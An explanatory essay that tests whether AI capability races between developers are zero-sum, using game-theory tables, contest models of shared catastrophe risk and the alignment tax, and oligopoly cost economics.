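# Whether AI capability races are zero-sum when a technique helps developers unequally

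## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI capability race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more capable AI systems than their rivals, or to build them sooner. The developer in front is the leader, and a developer behind it is a laggard. Both improve their systems partly by buying more computing power and partly by adopting new techniques, such as a better training algorithm or a method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A technique seldom helps everyone to the same degree, because developers differ in hardware, data and staff. A common argument about what follows from that has four steps:

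1. Developers race for a prize.
2. Only their position relative to one another decides who gets it.
3. So a technique that helps every developer equally is neutral.
4. So a technique that helps developers unequally moves value from one developer to another, and the one gains exactly what the other loses.

People seldom write out the whole argument, but its premises are easy to find. Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers writing in *Fortune*, see zero-sum framing throughout the debate on AI, including the charge that President Trump was "selling out" national security when he allowed Nvidia to export its H200 chips to China. An essay in Lawfare describes and rejects the strongest version of the first two premises, which holds that whichever nation first builds smarter-than-human AI will dominate the world order, possibly forever, and that the loser can at best hope to be dominated. The third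 and fourth steps resemble a model from the philosophy of science in Michael Strevens's *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), where research programs compete for a discovery and all the credit goes to whoever makes it first. Sharing information leaves each program's odds of beating the others unchanged if it speeds them all up by the same factor, but shifts the odds if it speeds one up more.

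Steps 3 and 4 do not follow from steps 1 and 2 alone. Step 2 establishes who gets the prize, but not how large the prize is, whether anyone will be able to collect it, or what developers lose by racing. Step 4 follows only if we assume that a technique changes none of these.

That assumption affects practical decisions. If the argument is right, a researcher who finds a training method that makes models more honest and a little cheaper to train need only ask, before publishing, whose odds of winning it would improve. The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns of a risk the argument leaves out, that a small speed-up for everyone can bring the first lethal system forward and leave less time to prevent it. A developer that is behind and believes step 4 would have to vote against an industry standard that helped it a great deal but helped the leader slightly more. Funders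 face the question too. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe, recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, with the money taken from research budgets if necessary.

### Zero-sum, positional and mixed-motive games

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A game is zero-sum, or constant-sum, if the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they do, so one player's gain is always the others' loss. The total need not be zero, because subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's payoff can make it zero without changing anyone's incentives.

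Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give algorithmic trading as an example, since a marginal advantage in speed lets a trader exploit tiny market inefficiencies. Suppose two trading firms spot the same mispriced share, worth 10 to whoever reaches it first. Each can upgrade to a faster model at no cost. If they are equally fast, each gets 5 on average. (The numbers in this table and the two after it are invented, and A's payoff comes first.)

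| | B keeps its old model | B upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its old model** | 5 / 5 (total 10) | 0 / 10 (total 10) |
| **A upgrades** | 10 / 0 (total 10) | 5 / 5 (total 10) |

The four-step argument is correct here. Upgrading both firms changes nothing, while upgrading only A moves 5 from B to A. But Pilz and colleagues caution in a footnote that markets where a small lead brings outsized benefits may not be zero-sum in the economic sense, because better models can enlarge the whole market.

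A good or payoff is positional if its value to its holder depends on rank or distance relative to others rather than on its absolute amount. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Routledge, the book's publisher, gives a Rembrandt and an elite private education as examples of goods whose scarcity no technology can relieve, and contrasts them with material goods such as flushing toilets and high-quality food. The encyclopedia entry *Positional Economy* gives the example that not everyone can be president of a company, however productive it becomes. In AI, being the first to build a superintelligent system is positional because only one developer can do it. A model that finds tumours on scans is closer to a material good, since the patient benefits whether or not a rival's model has also improved.

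It is easy to slide from "positional" to "zero-sum", and the slide is a mistake. Robert Frank, an economist who has made the same point with the antlers of elk, described in 2011 a group of qualified applicants for one investment-banking job. If the others wear £500 suits, a £1,200 suit makes a better impression; if everyone wears a £1,200 suit, nobody's chances have improved. Let there be two applicants, let the job be worth £10,000 to either, and let a lone expensive suit raise its wearer's chance from 50 to 60 percent. After subtracting the extra £700 for the expensive suit, the expected payoffs in pounds are:

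| | B wears the £500 suit | B wears the £1,200 suit |
|---|---|---|
| **A wears the £500 suit** | 5,000 / 5,000 (total 10,000) | 4,000 / 5,300 (total 9,300) |
| **A wears the £1,200 suit** | 5,300 / 4,000 (total 9,300) | 4,300 / 4,300 (total 8,600) |

Only the comparison between the suits affects who gets the job, as premise 2 requires. Yet when both applicants dress up, the total falls from £10,000 to £8,600 while their ranks stay the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI companies in the same position, with all of them investing less in safety than they would like and none gaining much advantage from it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers the reverse case, in which all developers would slow down together, keep their relative positions and find the risks easier to manage.

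The two applicants are rivals for the job, but they share an interest in cheap suits. A game in which the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide is called a mixed-motive game. AI developers may have a much larger common interest than the applicants do. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and each can be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins 80 percent of the time. Each hasty developer also has a 40 percent chance, independent of the other's, of causing a disaster that destroys the prize for both.

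| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5 / 5 (total 10) | 1.2 / 4.8 (total 6) |
| **A is hasty** | 4.8 / 1.2 (total 6) | 1.8 / 1.8 (total 3.6) |

If its rival is careful, haste raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent but leaves A slightly worse off, with 4.8 instead of 5. If its rival is hasty, haste leaves A better off, with 1.8 instead of 1.2. So each developer wants to beat the other but also benefits when the other is careful. The essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* applies the distinction to the United States and China, arguing that a race can leave both worse off in absolute terms even if one ends up with more power over the other.

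### The contest, the prize and the shared hazard

Economists call a game a contest when players put in effort to raise their chance, or their share, of a prize. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models an AI race this way. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A formula called a contest success function converts the developers' relative performance into their chances of winning. Using computing power for safety lowers the chance of a disaster. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss, even those that didn't cause it.

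That last feature means that developers share the hazard. Jensen and colleagues consider one version in which any developer can cause the disaster and another in which only the winner can. In both, a developer has a selfish reason to care how safe its rivals are, though that reason may have little influence in practice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

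"Prize" means whatever a developer gains by winning, such as profit, market share or military power. It need not go to a single winner. *The Tragedy of Productivity* grants that the winner-take-all assumption may be wrong if several developers reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery stop anyone from monopolising it. A second Lawfare essay says such leakage is normal because rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so a developer that moves ahead often helps its competitors advance too.

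### The alignment tax

Computing power that a developer uses for safety is not available for performance. This trade-off is part of what researchers call the alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the extra money, developer time or computing power that a safe system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an otherwise similar unsafe one. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values that people intend it to have.) As markovial and Dakara point out in *Alignment Tax*, the word "tax" can mislead because the burden is not only financial. If there were no tax, they write, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, aligning a system would remove all of its performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

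In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) gives two hypothetical examples of how much safety could set a developer back. In one, the work of keeping a finished AI under control takes another six months. In the other, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept either setback for a while, but in a close race either could let a less careful developer move ahead.

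Jensen and colleagues credit the term to work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which they date to 2019. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* cites his talk *Current work in AI alignment*, dated 3 April 2020. The idea goes back to at least 2017, since the same entry lists an article from that year by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, whose title includes the claim that aligning an advanced AI "adds significant development time". markovial and Dakara report that Christiano also distinguished between two responses: persuading companies and governments to pay the tax, and doing research that lowers it.

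The tax can in principle be negative, meaning that safety improves performance. Jensen and colleagues allow for this in their model and give self-driving cars as a possible example, because few customers would buy one that drove well but not safely. Alignment researchers disagree about how often this is true of AI in general.

### Capability techniques, safety techniques and techniques that are both

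A capability technique makes a system better at its tasks or lets it reach the same performance with fewer resources. Residual connections, for example, are shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a neural network's layers, which lets engineers train much deeper networks. Pilz and colleagues list them among the innovations in image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months.

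A safety technique lowers the chance or severity of harm. One example is a filter that screens a chatbot's conversations for help with building weapons. The filter uses some computing power on every request and sometimes blocks a harmless question, and it doesn't improve the answers ordinary customers get.

Some techniques improve both capability and safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Since people tend to prefer answers that are both useful and inoffensive, RLHF made chatbots more helpful and less toxic, and the leading developers all adopted it. But if a developer told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, RLHF would be only a capability technique. The label "capability technique" therefore fits a particular use of a technique better than the technique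 itself.

The difference matters a good deal for publication. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures is plausibly beneficial, but fears that openness about source code and science would narrow the gap between competitors just when a leader might need room to slow down.

### Level, gap and hazard effects

Three quantities describe a technique's value to a developer. The level effect is the value the technique would have if it changed neither the developer's position relative to rivals nor the risk of a disaster that hurts all developers. The gap effect is the value to the developer of the change in that position, and the hazard effect is the value to the developer of the change in that risk.

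In symbols, let a developer's payoff be U(x, g, h), where x is its own capability, g is its lead over its rival (a negative number for a laggard) and h is the probability of a shared disaster. For small changes,

$$\Delta U \approx \frac{\partial U}{\partial x}\Delta x + \frac{\partial U}{\partial g}\Delta g + \frac{\partial U}{\partial h}\Delta h$$

and the three terms on the right are the level, gap and hazard effects in that order. Holding g fixed while x rises amounts to imagining that the rival improves in step. The level effect is thus what a developer would gain from a technique that left it no further ahead and no further behind.

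Suppose a technique raises A's capability by 3 units and B's by 1. A's lead grows by 2 and B's shrinks by 2, so the changes in the gap are equal and opposite. The values of those changes need not be, because two units of lead may matter more to one developer than to the other. For step 4 to hold, the gap effects must cancel out and the level and hazard effects must sum to zero. Step 3 instead requires that neither developer gain or lose through its level or through the hazard when a technique leaves the gap unchanged.

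The weapons filter can have both negative and positive effects. If only A installs it, the filter uses some of A's computing power and blocks some questions, which is a negative level effect. A may also lose ground to B, which is a negative gap effect. If the filter prevents a disaster that would have hurt both companies, the hazard effect is positive for both, even though B did not install it.

The hazard effect also depends on how developers behave once they have a technique. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. If a filter halves the danger of each new model and the developer responds by releasing models twice as often, the danger over a year stays about the same.

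## Whether a race between AI developers is zero-sum

Step 2 of the four-step argument is the claim that only relative position decides who gets the prize, and step 3 is the inference that a technique which helps every developer equally is neutral. Both steps are vague without a rule for how position determines a developer's chance of winning. Economists have two standard rules, called contest success functions, and a technique that helps developers equally under one can help them unequally under the other.

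### Two meanings of "equally"

In the ratio form, which Jensen and colleagues use, a developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance added together:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

If A's performance is 3 and B's is 2, A wins with probability 3/5. Multiplying both performances by ten leaves A's chance at 3/5, because the factor of ten cancels. Adding ten to both lowers it to 13/25, or 52 percent.

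The logit form depends on differences instead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies it to the dates on which competing AI companies, or labs, reach a goal:

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}}$$

T is the number of months a lab needs, and κ (kappa) is how sensitive the contest is to arriving early. The odds of one lab against another depend only on the number of months between their arrivals, so they stay the same if every lab arrives a month sooner. When κ is zero, every lab has the same chance of winning, and when it is very high, the first lab to arrive almost always wins. Gan's main scenario sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then wins 55 percent of the time.

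Suppose lab A is 12 months from the goal and lab B is 18 months from it. For the ratio form, performance is speed, so a lab with half as many months left has twice the performance. The table shows A's chance of winning under each form, with Gan's sensitivity in the last column. All three techniques in the table help both labs equally in some sense.

| Technique | Months to go, A and B | A's chance, ratio form | A's chance, logit form |
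|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 and 18 | 60% | 61% |
| Doubles both labs' speed | 6 and 9 | 60% | 56% |
| Saves both labs three months | 9 and 15 | 62.5% | 61% |
| Doubles both labs' research productivity while computing power grows | 7.0 and 11.2 | 62% | 58% |

If both labs double their speed, B still takes 1.5 times as long as A, so A's chance of winning doesn't change under the ratio form. But A's lead shrinks from six months to three, which lowers its odds under the logit form from about 1.57 to 1.25. If both labs instead save three months, A's chance doesn't change under the logit form but rises slightly under the ratio form.

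The last row uses Gan's formula for arrival dates, in which growing stocks of chips double a lab's research capacity every year. A slower lab does more of its work late, when it has more chips, so doubling research productivity does not halve the time it takes. B now takes 1.6 times as long as A, but A's lead has fallen to 4.2 months. A therefore gains under the ratio form and loses under the difference form. If two labs start with different arrival dates, any technique that brings those dates forward must change the ratio, the difference or both, because together they determine the dates.

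Which form is better depends on what kind of lead wins the prize. If customers sign up with whoever has the best product and can switch later, a lead in calendar months is a natural measure. But when progress accelerates, a short lead late in the race may matter as much as a long one early on. In Gan's scenario, a lab takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to the goal and about 3 months to cover the second. A rival three months behind is therefore only halfway there when the leader finishes. The logit contest gives that lead no more weight than a three-month lead in a slow-moving industry.

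### Equal help can still change the hazard

Even a technique that leaves every developer's chance of winning exactly where it was need not be neutral. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster depend partly on its own performance:

$$s_i = A_i X_{s,i}^{\alpha}\, p_i^{-\theta}$$

X is the computing power a developer uses for safety, A and α describe how well that computing power works, and θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose two developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, so the chance that both avoid one is 81 percent. A new technique then doubles the performance of both, and neither changes how it uses its computing power. Each still has an even chance of winning.

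If θ is 1, each developer's safety odds halve to 4.5 to 1, and the probability that both avoid a disaster drops from 81 to 67 percent. If θ is −1, which means that better systems are also safer, that probability rises to 90 percent. The technique leaves safety unchanged only if θ is zero.

Jensen and colleagues also assume a fixed prize. They caution in a footnote that one of their results depends on this assumption, since developers may value performance for its own sake. If developers do, a technique that helps everyone also has a positive level effect, and step 3 is wrong for a second reason.

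### A payoff with one positional part

Gan's model makes it possible to see how much of a lab's payoff is positional. Three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A larger share gets it to the end sooner, but with less time to learn how to make its systems safe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stood to gain. The payoff of lab n is

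$$U_n = \underbrace{e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)}}_{\text{survival}} \times \underbrace{e^{-rT(x_n)}}_{\text{discounting}} \times \big(\underbrace{\Pi p_n}_{\text{prize}} + \underbrace{B}_{\text{base stake}}\big)$$

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, where N is the number of labs and H is the danger that builds up when a lab spends a share x on research. The second discounts the payoff by 0.25 percent for each month before it arrives. In the bracket, Π is a commercial prize that only one lab wins, with each lab's chance of winning given by the earlier logit formula, and B is what a lab is worth even if a rival wins.

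Only the split of the prize is constant-sum, because the chances of winning always add up to 1. Each lab's base stake does not depend on its rank. A lab that arrives sooner discounts its payoff less, and this part of its gain does not reduce its rivals' payoffs. Survival goes up or down for all three labs together. Gan sets the prize at three times the base stake, which makes it half of the industry's total value. So even with no danger and no discounting, half of that value would not depend on who wins.

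Gan compares racing with following a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, and works out what happens if one lab slows down by itself. The payoffs in the next table come from putting Gan's results into the formula with the base stake set to 1.

| | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of the prize | Payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 | 75% | 33% each | 0.48 each | 1.4 |
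| One lab slows alone | 69 for it, about 20 for its rivals | 57% | 1% for it, 49% for each rival | 0.38 for it, 1.01 for each rival | 2.4 |
| A common rule slows all three | 69 | 6% | 33% each | 1.59 each | 4.8 |

Under the common rule, no lab has a better chance of winning the prize than it had in the race, yet each lab's payoff more than triples. The case of the lone slow lab directly tests step 4. That lab gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize and loses about 0.10, while each of its two rivals gains more than 0.50. In a zero-sum game, the rivals' combined gain would have been only about 0.10.

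### How much delay a lab will accept

The three labs finish in 18 months, although all of them would do better by taking 69. Gan explains this with the hurdle, which is the amount of danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, so removing 1 percent of hazard makes survival about 1 percent more likely than it was. The calculation below is for three labs that are level.

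1. A month's delay costs a lab 0.25 percent of its payoff through discounting.
2. It also lowers the lab's chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, from 33.3 to 31.6. That is a twentieth of its chance, and the prize makes up half of what it expects to get, so its payoff falls by another 2.5 percent.
3. In return, the lab's own systems become safer. But they carry only a third of the industry's hazard. If a month's delay by everyone would remove an amount V, a month's delay by one lab removes V/3.
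4. So the lab accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means that V must be at least 8.25 percent. Gan rounds this to 8.3.

In symbols, with π standing for the prize's share of the industry's value, the lab accepts the month if

$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Under a common rule the hurdle is only 0.25 percent, because everyone slows down together, all of V counts and nobody's chance of the prize changes. Gan therefore splits the racing hurdle into 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard that a lab ignores and about 7.5 for the contest. Gan also finds that the hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent if labs published all their capability findings at once.

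The contest's 7.5 is the private loss of 2.5 percent from step 2 multiplied by three, and the multiplier applies only because each lab counts just a third of the hazard. The contest and this undercounting strengthen each other, so the contest's share of the blame depends on which we remove first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each lab first counts all the hazard from its own research, the probability drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Gan reports both shares and their average, 65 percent. In a second scenario, where a race at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the two shares are 69 and 20 percent.

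These figures are not measurements of the AI industry, and Gan calls the inputs scenarios rather than estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and then picks the sensitivity that makes this their best choice. The contest's 7.5 is therefore what remains of the 8.3 after subtracting the other two parts. It is how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, and is not evidence that real contests are that strong.

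The fitted sensitivity also depends on the assumed size of the prize. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the same method would give a sensitivity of 0.15, and the technique that doubles both labs' speed would cut the leader's odds from 2.46 to 1.57.

The fit fails altogether if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. The danger is then so small that discounting and the uncounted hazard would make labs move faster than Gan assumes, even without competition. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an estimate that also covers slower futures. That seems right to me, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

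Under Gan's numbers, a technique that helps every lab equally can also leave them all worse off. Suppose it brings all three arrival dates forward by a month while the labs keep half of their computing power on research. Nobody's odds change. Each payoff gains 0.25 percent because it is discounted less, but loses about 8.3 percent to the extra hazard, so every lab's payoff falls by roughly 8 percent.

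The labs could avoid that loss by doing less research. In Gan's equations, a uniform gain in research productivity has the same effect as a larger research share, so the labs would cut their shares to return to the old pace. The race would then go on as before, as step 3 predicts, but only because the labs had cut back. They would also have spare computing power to serve customers, and Gan's payoff leaves out what those customers pay.

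### Racing at a loss

In Gan's scenario a racing lab still expects to gain, because a catastrophe only reduces its payoff to zero. Other models allow for losses. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. They find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that above this size firms expect to lose and still race.

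Dziuda argued in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gains 10 and every firm loses 12 in a disaster. A rival is already racing, with a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, so a firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −6. If the firm joins, the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent, and each firm is equally likely to win if there is no disaster. Its expected payoff is then 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 12 = −5.2, which is better than staying out, though both firms would be at zero if neither raced. Joining raises the firm's expected payoff by 0.8 but lowers the rival's by 4.2, from −1 to −5.2, so the race in this example is not zero-sum.

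Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider what happens when every firm has more resources, which is about the closest their model comes to a technique that helps everyone. AGI always arrives sooner, but whether it also becomes more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to the Harris School's article, extra resources can make the race safer when there are few competitors, because firms can spend on safety as well as speed.

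The number of firms matters in both models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power and similarly finds that, in the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The models differ more on the effect of restraint. According to the Harris School's article, if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's main scenario, rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint and respond only partly to a large one.

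Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker conclusion about why the danger may not deter anyone. Two developers are each able to deploy AGI, and the first to do so is the leader. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the probability that it is safe (no relation to Gan's π), D the cost of a disaster to each developer, I the cost of deploying and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are

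$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The disaster term is the same in both, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

$$L - F = (1-2S)\pi V - I$$

Suppose the system has a one-half chance of being safe and costs the leader 1 to deploy. If it is safe, the leader gains 10 and the follower gains nothing. If it causes a disaster, each developer loses 20. The leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −10, so each would rather lead. If each would lose 40 in a disaster instead, the expected payoffs are −16 and −20, and leading is still better by 4.

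Tan calls the range of system values at which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". When a disaster costs 20, the region runs from 2 to 22, while a planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until the system was worth 42. A worse disaster widens the region by raising only its upper end. Sharing the prize raises the lower end. In this example, the follower would need about 48 percent of the value for the developers to wait as long as the planner.

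In Tan's model, each developer's incentives depend only on the difference between first and second place, but the payoffs are not zero-sum. The two developers' combined expected payoff is −16 when the loss from a disaster is 20 and −36 when it is 40.

How far this applies to real developers depends on their rivals, because the disaster term cancels only if a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system whenever the developer held back. Tan defends this assumption by treating the race as already under way, and contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Gan's labs fall between these cases because each lab's own systems account for a third of the hazard. A lab that slows down therefore reduces the danger to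 itself, but by less than a common rule would.

If developers think their rivals are less careful than they are, the size of the disaster matters again, but a larger potential disaster pushes them to go faster. Suppose a developer in Tan's model believes its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. If a disaster would mean a loss of 20, being first is worth an extra 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the developer. That is more than the deployment cost of 1, so the developer would rather go first even if the system earned it nothing.

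Being second can also be an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. The leader's progress then helps firms that are behind, and too few firms may enter the market.

### The positional part of the race

The positional part of an AI race is the division of the prize among the developers, provided there is still a prize to divide. The four-step argument is correct about the odds within that part. When a technique doubles the speed of the labs that were 12 and 18 months from the goal, A's chance of winning under the logit form falls by about 5.5 percentage points and B's rises by the same amount.

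The labs' payoffs need not be zero-sum. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and that, before adopting the technique, the labs have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, with expected payoffs of 5.5 for A and 3.5 for B. If the faster race lowers that chance to 80 percent, A's expected payoff falls to about 4.4, while B's barely changes. If it lowers the chance to 75 percent, B's also falls, to 3.3, even though the technique has halved B's distance from A.

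## Who gains and who loses when a capability technique helps unequally

According to step 4 of the argument, when a technique helps two developers unequally, one gains exactly what the other loses. The models of Gan and Tan combine a prize with the risk of a disaster. An ordinary market without that risk is a cleaner test of this step, especially if the technique changes developers' production costs but not how fast or how carefully they work.

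### Two developers in one market

In Cournot competition, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the whole amount. Suppose developers A and B sell the same AI service. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs either of them 40 to produce, mostly in computing power. With q for output and c for unit cost, A's profit is

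$$\Pi_A = (100 - q_A - q_B - c_A)\,q_A$$

Whatever B produces, A does best by producing half of 100 − c_A − q_B. The same holds for B with the letters swapped, and solving the two conditions together gives

$$q_A = \frac{100 - 2c_A + c_B}{3}, \qquad \Pi_A = q_A^2$$

When both developers have costs of 40 per unit, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and makes a profit of 400. *Cost Variations in a Differentiated Good Oligopoly* (Jurgan, 2009) derives the general version for any number of firms and for products that are not identical.

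If a technique lowers both developers' costs by 10, each earns about 544, or 144 more than before. Equal help therefore benefits both in this example, even though neither moves ahead of the other.

Now suppose the technique lowers A's cost by 10 but B's by only 4. The table shows the profits for each combination of choices, with A's first.

| | B keeps its old method | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its old method** | 400 / 400 (total 800) | 348 / 514 (total 862) |
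| **A adopts** | 711 / 278 (total 989) | 642 / 374 (total 1,016) |

When both adopt the technique, A gains 242 and B loses 26, even though B's own costs fall. Customers also gain, because the price drops from 60 to about 55. Consumer surplus, the amount customers would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay, rises from 800 to about 998. A could pay B 26 in compensation and still keep 216, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game.

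The extra 216 comes almost entirely from level effects. If A had saved only 4, the same as B, B would have earned 455. B's level effect is therefore +55, and A's additional saving of 6 gives B a gap effect of −81. For A, the level effect is +144 and the gap effect is +97. The two gap effects nearly cancel, much as step 4 requires, but the level effects add about 200.

### Adopting a technique and wishing it existed

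B would prefer that the technique did not exist, because it would then earn 400 instead of 374. B still adopts it, because adopting pays more whatever A does. If A has adopted, B earns 374 by adopting and 278 by refusing. If A has not adopted, B earns 514 by adopting first and 400 by refusing. B's decision to adopt is therefore consistent with objecting to the technique and being worse off because it was invented.

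The conditions for the two attitudes differ. B adopts if the technique lowers its cost at all, provided that installing it costs less than the 96 that separates 374 from 278. To be glad that the technique exists, B needs a larger saving. Let s be the amount by which a technique lowers a developer's unit cost. From the formula for output, B's output changes by

$$\Delta q_B = \frac{2s_B - s_A}{3}$$

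Since profit is output squared, B gains only if its own saving exceeds half of A's. Half of A's saving is 5 and B saved only 4, so B lost. If B had saved 6, it would have earned 427 and gained from the technique, even though A's cost advantage would still have grown by 4.

A earns 711 if B doesn't have the technique and 642 if B does, so A has a reason to keep it secret.

### What economists know about cost changes

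The idea that a firm can lose from a change that lowers its costs is an old one in the economics of oligopoly, meaning markets with only a few sellers. In *Prices, Profits and Taxes in Oligopoly*, Seade (1983) found that when identical firms' unit costs all rise by the same amount, their profits rise if and only if the elasticity of the slope of the demand curve is greater than 2. That elasticity measures how sharply the curve steepens as output falls. It is zero for a straight-line demand curve like the one above.

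A technique that cuts everyone's costs equally can also lower everyone's profit. Suppose customers buy only 0.8 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price. If two identical firms' costs fall from 40 to 30, the price falls from about 107 to 80 and each firm's profit drops by about 6 percent. High costs had made both firms hold back output, as a cartel would, and the technique removes that restraint. Seade illustrates how higher costs can raise profits with the big oil companies, whose profits rose after the price of crude jumped in the 1970s, but doesn't claim to have analysed the oil industry seriously. With demand of this type, AI developers would lose from equal help only if customers spent less on AI in total as it became cheaper.

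Seade believed that the rule carried over to firms of different sizes. Kimmel (1992), in *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits*, found instead that a firm's market share matters too. In one example that supports Kimmel, two firms have unit costs of about 53 and 80, and their customers buy 1.5 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price. The first firm has 70 percent of the market. If a technique saves both firms 5 per unit, the first firm's profit rises by about 9 percent and the second's falls by about 7 percent.

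Seade left out changes that affect firms unequally. Février and Linnemer (2004), in *Idiosyncratic shocks in an asymmetric Cournot oligopoly*, cover these by splitting any change in costs into an average part, which is the same for every firm, and a part that changes only the spread between firms. If A saves 10 and B saves 4, the average part is a saving of 7 for each, and the spread lowers A's cost by a further 3 and raises B's by 3. The average part raises each developer's profit from 400 to 499. The spread then adds 143 to A's profit and takes 125 from B's, but it doesn't change the price, which in this market depends only on average cost.

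That second part comes about as close as a market can to changing only the firms' relative positions, but it still leaves a surplus of 18, because A now produces some of the units that B would have produced at a higher cost. Shaffer and Salant, in *Unequal treatment of identical agents in cournot equilibrium*, prove more generally that if the sum of the firms' unit costs stays the same, making those costs more unequal lowers the total cost of production and leaves revenue unchanged.

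A technique that favours the laggard can have the opposite effect. Jurgan credits Lahiri and Ono with showing, in 1988, that a cost reduction at a relatively inefficient firm may make society as a whole worse off. Suppose A's unit cost is 30 and B's is 60, and a technique that only B can use lowers B's cost to 55. B gains 33 and customers gain 62.5, but A loses 108, so together they lose about 12. B has taken sales from a rival that could serve the same customers far more cheaply. Seen purely as a question of profit and price, then, unequal help can add value or destroy it, depending partly on who receives the larger share. (A laggard that catches up may bring other benefits, such as a check on the leader's power, which the calculation omits.)

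### Competition on price

Who gains depends heavily on whether developers compete on quantity or on price. If two developers sell identical services, have no limit on capacity and compete by undercutting each other, the price falls to their unit cost of 40 and neither makes a profit. A technique that helps them equally, cutting each one's unit cost by 10, lowers the price to 30. Customers get the whole benefit, and the developers are no better or worse off.

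If the savings are 10 for A and 4 for B, A charges just under 36, sells 64 units and earns about 384. B earns nothing, as before, so A's gain costs B nothing, which is very different from step 4.

Buyers also receive more of the benefit under price competition than in the Cournot market. An equal saving of 10 lowers the price by the full 10 under price competition, but by only 6.7 in the Cournot market. According to RBB Economics' *Cost Pass Through Report*, customers in many models receive more of an industry-wide saving as competition intensifies, unless the demand curve is very convex.

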